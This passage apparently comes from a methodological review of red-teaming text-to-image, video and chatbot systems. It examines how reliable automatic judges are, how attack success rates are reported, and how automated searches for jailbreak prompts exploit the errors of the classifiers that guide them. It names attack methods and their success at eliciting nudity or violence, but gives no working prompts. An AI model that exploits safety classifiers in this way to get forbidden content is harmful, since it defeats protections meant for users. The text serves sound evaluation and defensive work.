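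Even with human judges, the success rate depends on how many must agree. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, 36.5% of ADVPIE's cases counted as successful if at least one of three people judged them so, but only 12.0% did if a majority had to agree.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 images, of which 20 are real failures. The judge catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good images:

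real failures flagged = 0.80 × 20 = 16

false alarms = 0.05 × 980 = 49

reported rate = (16 + 49) / 1,000 = 6.5%

The judge flags images at more than three times the true rate of 2%, and three quarters of the images it flags are fine. Judging several images per prompt, or several views of a 3D object, adds further false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If a is the true failure rate, t the share of failures the judge catches and f the share of good outputs it wrongly flags, then on average

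reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

If 60% of the images were failures, the same judge would report a failure rate of 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 50%. It overstates true rates below 20% and understates those above.

Automatic judges understate attack success rates in practice. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes checking an automatic judge against 400 human-labelled cases from two chatbots. The judge missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and rarely raised false alarms.

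False alarms are the greater danger with well-protected commercial image generators, because real failures are rare. Kharlapenko and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge, with written criteria tuned against human labels. People then checked what it flagged. The table shows the share of prompts that produced forbidden nudity in at least one of three images.

| Generator | According to the judge | Confirmed by people |
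|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Even this carefully tuned judge overstated the rate by at least half on every generator, and its errors varied by category. On Nano Banana 2, its raw estimates were 54.9% for graphic violence and 50.5% for self-injury. Correcting them with human-labelled samples lowered them to 20.9% and 47.0%. A developer who relied on the raw scores would therefore have worked on graphic violence first, even though the corrected rate was higher for self-injury.

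### ADVPIE's results under three judges

Ma and colleagues scored four search methods with Gemma 3, LLaVA Guard and Google's SafeSearch. The table shows success rates on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

| Method | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVPIE | 57.83% | 45.41% | 1.70% |
| FLIRT | 50.06% | 43.36% | 1.31% |
| ART | 45.08% | 34.42% | 1.58% |
| Groot | 22.24% | 17.71% | 0.47% |

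FLIRT's success rate is 38 times as high under Gemma as under SafeSearch. Ma and colleagues note that SafeSearch covers only a few kinds of content, mainly adult and violent images, and flags even those cautiously. The caution seems to matter a great deal, since ADVPIE's success rate for violence, which SafeSearch does cover, was 48.0% under Gemma and 1.7% under SafeSearch on the commercial Stable Diffusion service.

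Judges that look for the same thing tend to agree more closely. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), for example, reports success rates under two detectors of sexual content. The largest difference was between 100% and 84%, which still leaves the 100% in doubt.

The three judges agree more on the ranking of the methods than on their success rates. ADVPIE ranks first and Groot last under all three. FLIRT and ART swap places under SafeSearch, but they differ there by only about 18 of roughly 6,600 prompts.

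Gemma's figures for ADVPIE need extra caution because Gemma also guides the search. If it consistently misclassifies some kind of harmless image as harmful, it will steer ADVPIE towards such images and count them as successes. Ma and colleagues describe the final scoring as independent of the search, but it is not independent when Gemma does both.

If this effect were large, ADVPIE's lead over FLIRT should shrink when the judge is LLaVA Guard, which plays no part in the search. The lead falls from 7.8 points to 2.1 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but hardly changes on FLUX (9.4 and 9.1 points). The comparison may understate the effect, because Ma and colleagues changed FLIRT's scoring to match ADVPIE's, so Gemma may have guided both searches.

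### Errors that vision-language judges miss

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) measures what judges overlook by planting errors in good outputs. For images, Gemini 3 Pro Image generated a picture for each of 750 prompts. A language model then wrote an instruction for damaging each picture, such as turning a shadow towards the light, and the image model carried it out. People checked every edit to separate real errors from harmless changes. The full test has over 4,000 cases, including written answers about images.

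The four judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. The table gives the range across them for generated images. Depending on the method, a judge was counted as missing an error if it left the score unchanged, failed to prefer the original, or gave the damaged image full marks. A harmless edit should not have changed the verdict.

| Judging method | Missed a planted error | Reacted to a harmless edit |
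|---|---|---|
| Score one image | 46–55% | 32–45% |
| Score one image on separate aspects | 33–47% | 40–57% |
| Compare two images | 32–36% | 65–80% |
| Compare two images on separate aspects | 18–26% | 81–89% |
| Score one image against a correct one | 22–30% | 64–70% |

Most automated searches show the judge one image at a time, which is the least sensitive method here. When scoring single images, Gemini changed its score for 54% of the planted errors but also for 45% of the harmless edits, so many of its apparent detections probably had little to do with the errors.

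Khan and colleagues recommend comparing two images on separate aspects, which catches the most errors. Gen3DEval already judges 3D objects by comparison. But judges that compare images also tend to find differences that don't matter, and a search usually has no correct image to compare with. Comparison may also have been easier in Khan and colleagues' test than in practice, because each damaged image was an edited copy of the original.

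Violations of physics were the hardest errors for judges to detect, and clashes of style, such as realistic people in a flat cartoon, were the easiest. Judges sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score. Giving them more time to reason didn't reliably help, and the highest reasoning setting made single-image scoring worse than the medium one. These results concern incorrect content, so they don't show how often the same models miss nudity or gore.

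### Describing a video before judging it

A judge that watches a video and gives a verdict in one step has to notice what happens and decide whether it is right. Sanli, Tezcan and colleagues (2025), in *PhysVidBench*, separated the two tasks. Their test covers everyday uses of objects, such as lifting an egg yolk out of a bowl by squeezing a plastic bottle and letting it suck up the yolk. The evaluation works as follows:

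1. A language model turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions about what should happen, and people review them.
2. A vision-language model writes eight descriptions of the finished video, one general and seven about particular aspects, such as force or the order of events.
3. Another language model answers the questions from the descriptions alone, without access to the video or the prompt.

Fifteen people answered the same questions about 120 videos from four generators. Their answers correlated with the automatic ones at 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the generator. For Qwen2.5-VL, the best judge that took the videos as direct input, the correlation was 0.21 to 0.47. Two other models output "yes" for nearly every question.

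The two approaches used different models, which could explain part of the gap. But when Sanli and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL write the descriptions, the scores stayed much the same, which suggests the separation itself helps. Separation also makes mistakes easier to trace, because a tester can read the description behind each answer.

The method depends on what the descriptions mention. If they omit the yolk entering the bottle, the answer is "no", and a search for failures would record a false alarm. A manual check found that the descriptions covered 98.5% of the relevant events, so such omissions were rare in the test. Sanli and colleagues don't recommend the method for continuous motion, such as flames or waves, which is hard to describe in words. Hayes and colleagues' FineGRAIN judge uses similar questions but skips the descriptions.

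### When a search exploits its judge

A search keeps any prompt that scores well, including those the judge scored too high by mistake. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three earlier methods, each with its own judge, then rescored the results with their tuned version of Gemini. Curiosity's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and FGPI fell from 55 successful prompts out of 75 to 5.

The remaining method, RPG-RT, succeeded on DALL·E 3 for 17 of 33 prompts according to NudeNet, a nudity detector. Gemini confirmed only 3 of 990 images, which came from at most 3 of the prompts. On the researchers' labelled sample of DALL·E 3 images, NudeNet caught only 8% of the violations, but two thirds of its flags were correct. Its flags were evidently much less reliable on images from RPG-RT, whose search had optimised for them. Testers therefore need to check the judge on outputs from the search they are evaluating.

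Better judges also made the searches more productive. When Gemini guided the search, RPG-RT's success rate on DALL·E 3 rose from 0.3% to 1.7% of images, and Curiosity's rate on an easier test system rose from 0% to 13%. But Gemini also did the final scoring, so some of this gain may come from images it wrongly counted as successes.

A search can collect false alarms just by trying often enough, even if it doesn't learn from its judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines a method for attacking chatbots that tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. Across all the methods, people considered only 22% of 6,642 flagged answers harmful.

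On a balanced set of these answers, other automatic judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge had already counted every answer in the set as a success, rightly or wrongly, so the set left out easy cases such as plain refusals. The finding therefore applies only to the answers a search returns, which are a subset of what a chatbot writes.

### Which safeguards help

The simplest safeguard is to score the final results with a judge that didn't guide the search, as with MultiMon's relevance classifier. Another is to combine several judges during the search, as *GenBreak* (2025) does with three image-safety models, so that a prompt has to score well with more than one. Both measures help only if the judges make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on answers that all the other judges had misjudged.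 If their errors had been independent, it would have been right 54% of the time on those answers too.

Human checks on a sample are therefore hard to replace. When failures are rare, people can often check everything the judge flags. In the invented example with 1,000 images, they would look at 65 images to find the 16 real failures among them. To estimate how many failures the judge missed, they also need to check a random sample of the images it passed.

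Human checkers also disagree, especially about some kinds of harm. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Kharlapenko and colleagues measured 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity but 0.24 for hateful content. In fields such as surgery, the checkers also need to be experts.

Publishing the failures lets others apply their own judge and definition of failure. If the content is unsafe to publish, researchers could instead give an independent team private access to rescore it.

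### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for meaningfully comparing success rates. The rates have to estimate comparable quantities, and a rate based on one attempt is not comparable to a rate based on 392 attempts. Each rate also has to measure its quantity validly, which requires suitable prompts and a judge whose errors don't distort the comparison.

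Using the same judge on two generators doesn't guarantee that their reported attack success rates are comparable. Suppose half the attacks on each generator succeed, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first, it detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second generator looks much less safe, although only the judge's errors differ.

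Published rates for image generators often don't meet these conditions. *ART*'s own figures imply a success rate of 64% on one version of FLUX, with six classifiers and five images per prompt. Ma and colleagues tested ART on another version with three images per prompt, and got 43.8% with Gemma as the judge, 0.8% with SafeSearch and 5.5% by a majority vote of three people. These numbers can't show which version of FLUX is safer. MultiMon's success rates, which count similar embeddings, aren't comparable with any of them.

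A known error rate makes it possible to correct a reported rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring t and f on outputs that people have labelled. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives

corrected rate = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

In the invented example, the corrected rate is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%, which is the true rate. But if the tester had measured f on only 200 good images, f could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and the corrected rate anywhere from 0% to about 6%. When failures are rare, people's time is usually better spent checking the flagged images.

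The judge's error rates must also be measured on outputs from the generator under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one set of error rates to several models without justification, because even a small remaining bias can reverse the order of models with similar scores.

### What a report should state

In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting the results of red-teaming. Only half of the six exercises they examined had published specific examples of harmful outputs. They proposed a list of questions for testers to answer, including which version of the model they tested, which protections were active and what resources they used. Together with the later work on judges, this suggests that a report should give:

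- the generator's version, settings and safety filters, and the date of the test
- the source and number of the prompts, with separate results for each category
- the number of outputs per prompt, and whether a single bad one counts as a failure
- a written definition of failure, with examples of borderline cases
- the judge's version and threshold, and whether it also guided the search
- the judge's misses and false alarms on human-labelled outputs from the same search and generator, and how often the people agreed
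- the raw rate and the confirmed or corrected rate, with a margin of error
- the rate for ordinary prompts under the same judge

A test of driving scenes might report its central result like this, with invented figures. The generator made one image for each of 2,000 prompts, and the judge flagged 130 of them, or 6.5%. Two driving engineers checked all 130 and confirmed 32, or 1.6% of the 2,000 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 2.2%. They also checked 300 of the unflagged images and found one failure, which suggests about six among all 1,870, though there could be more than 30.
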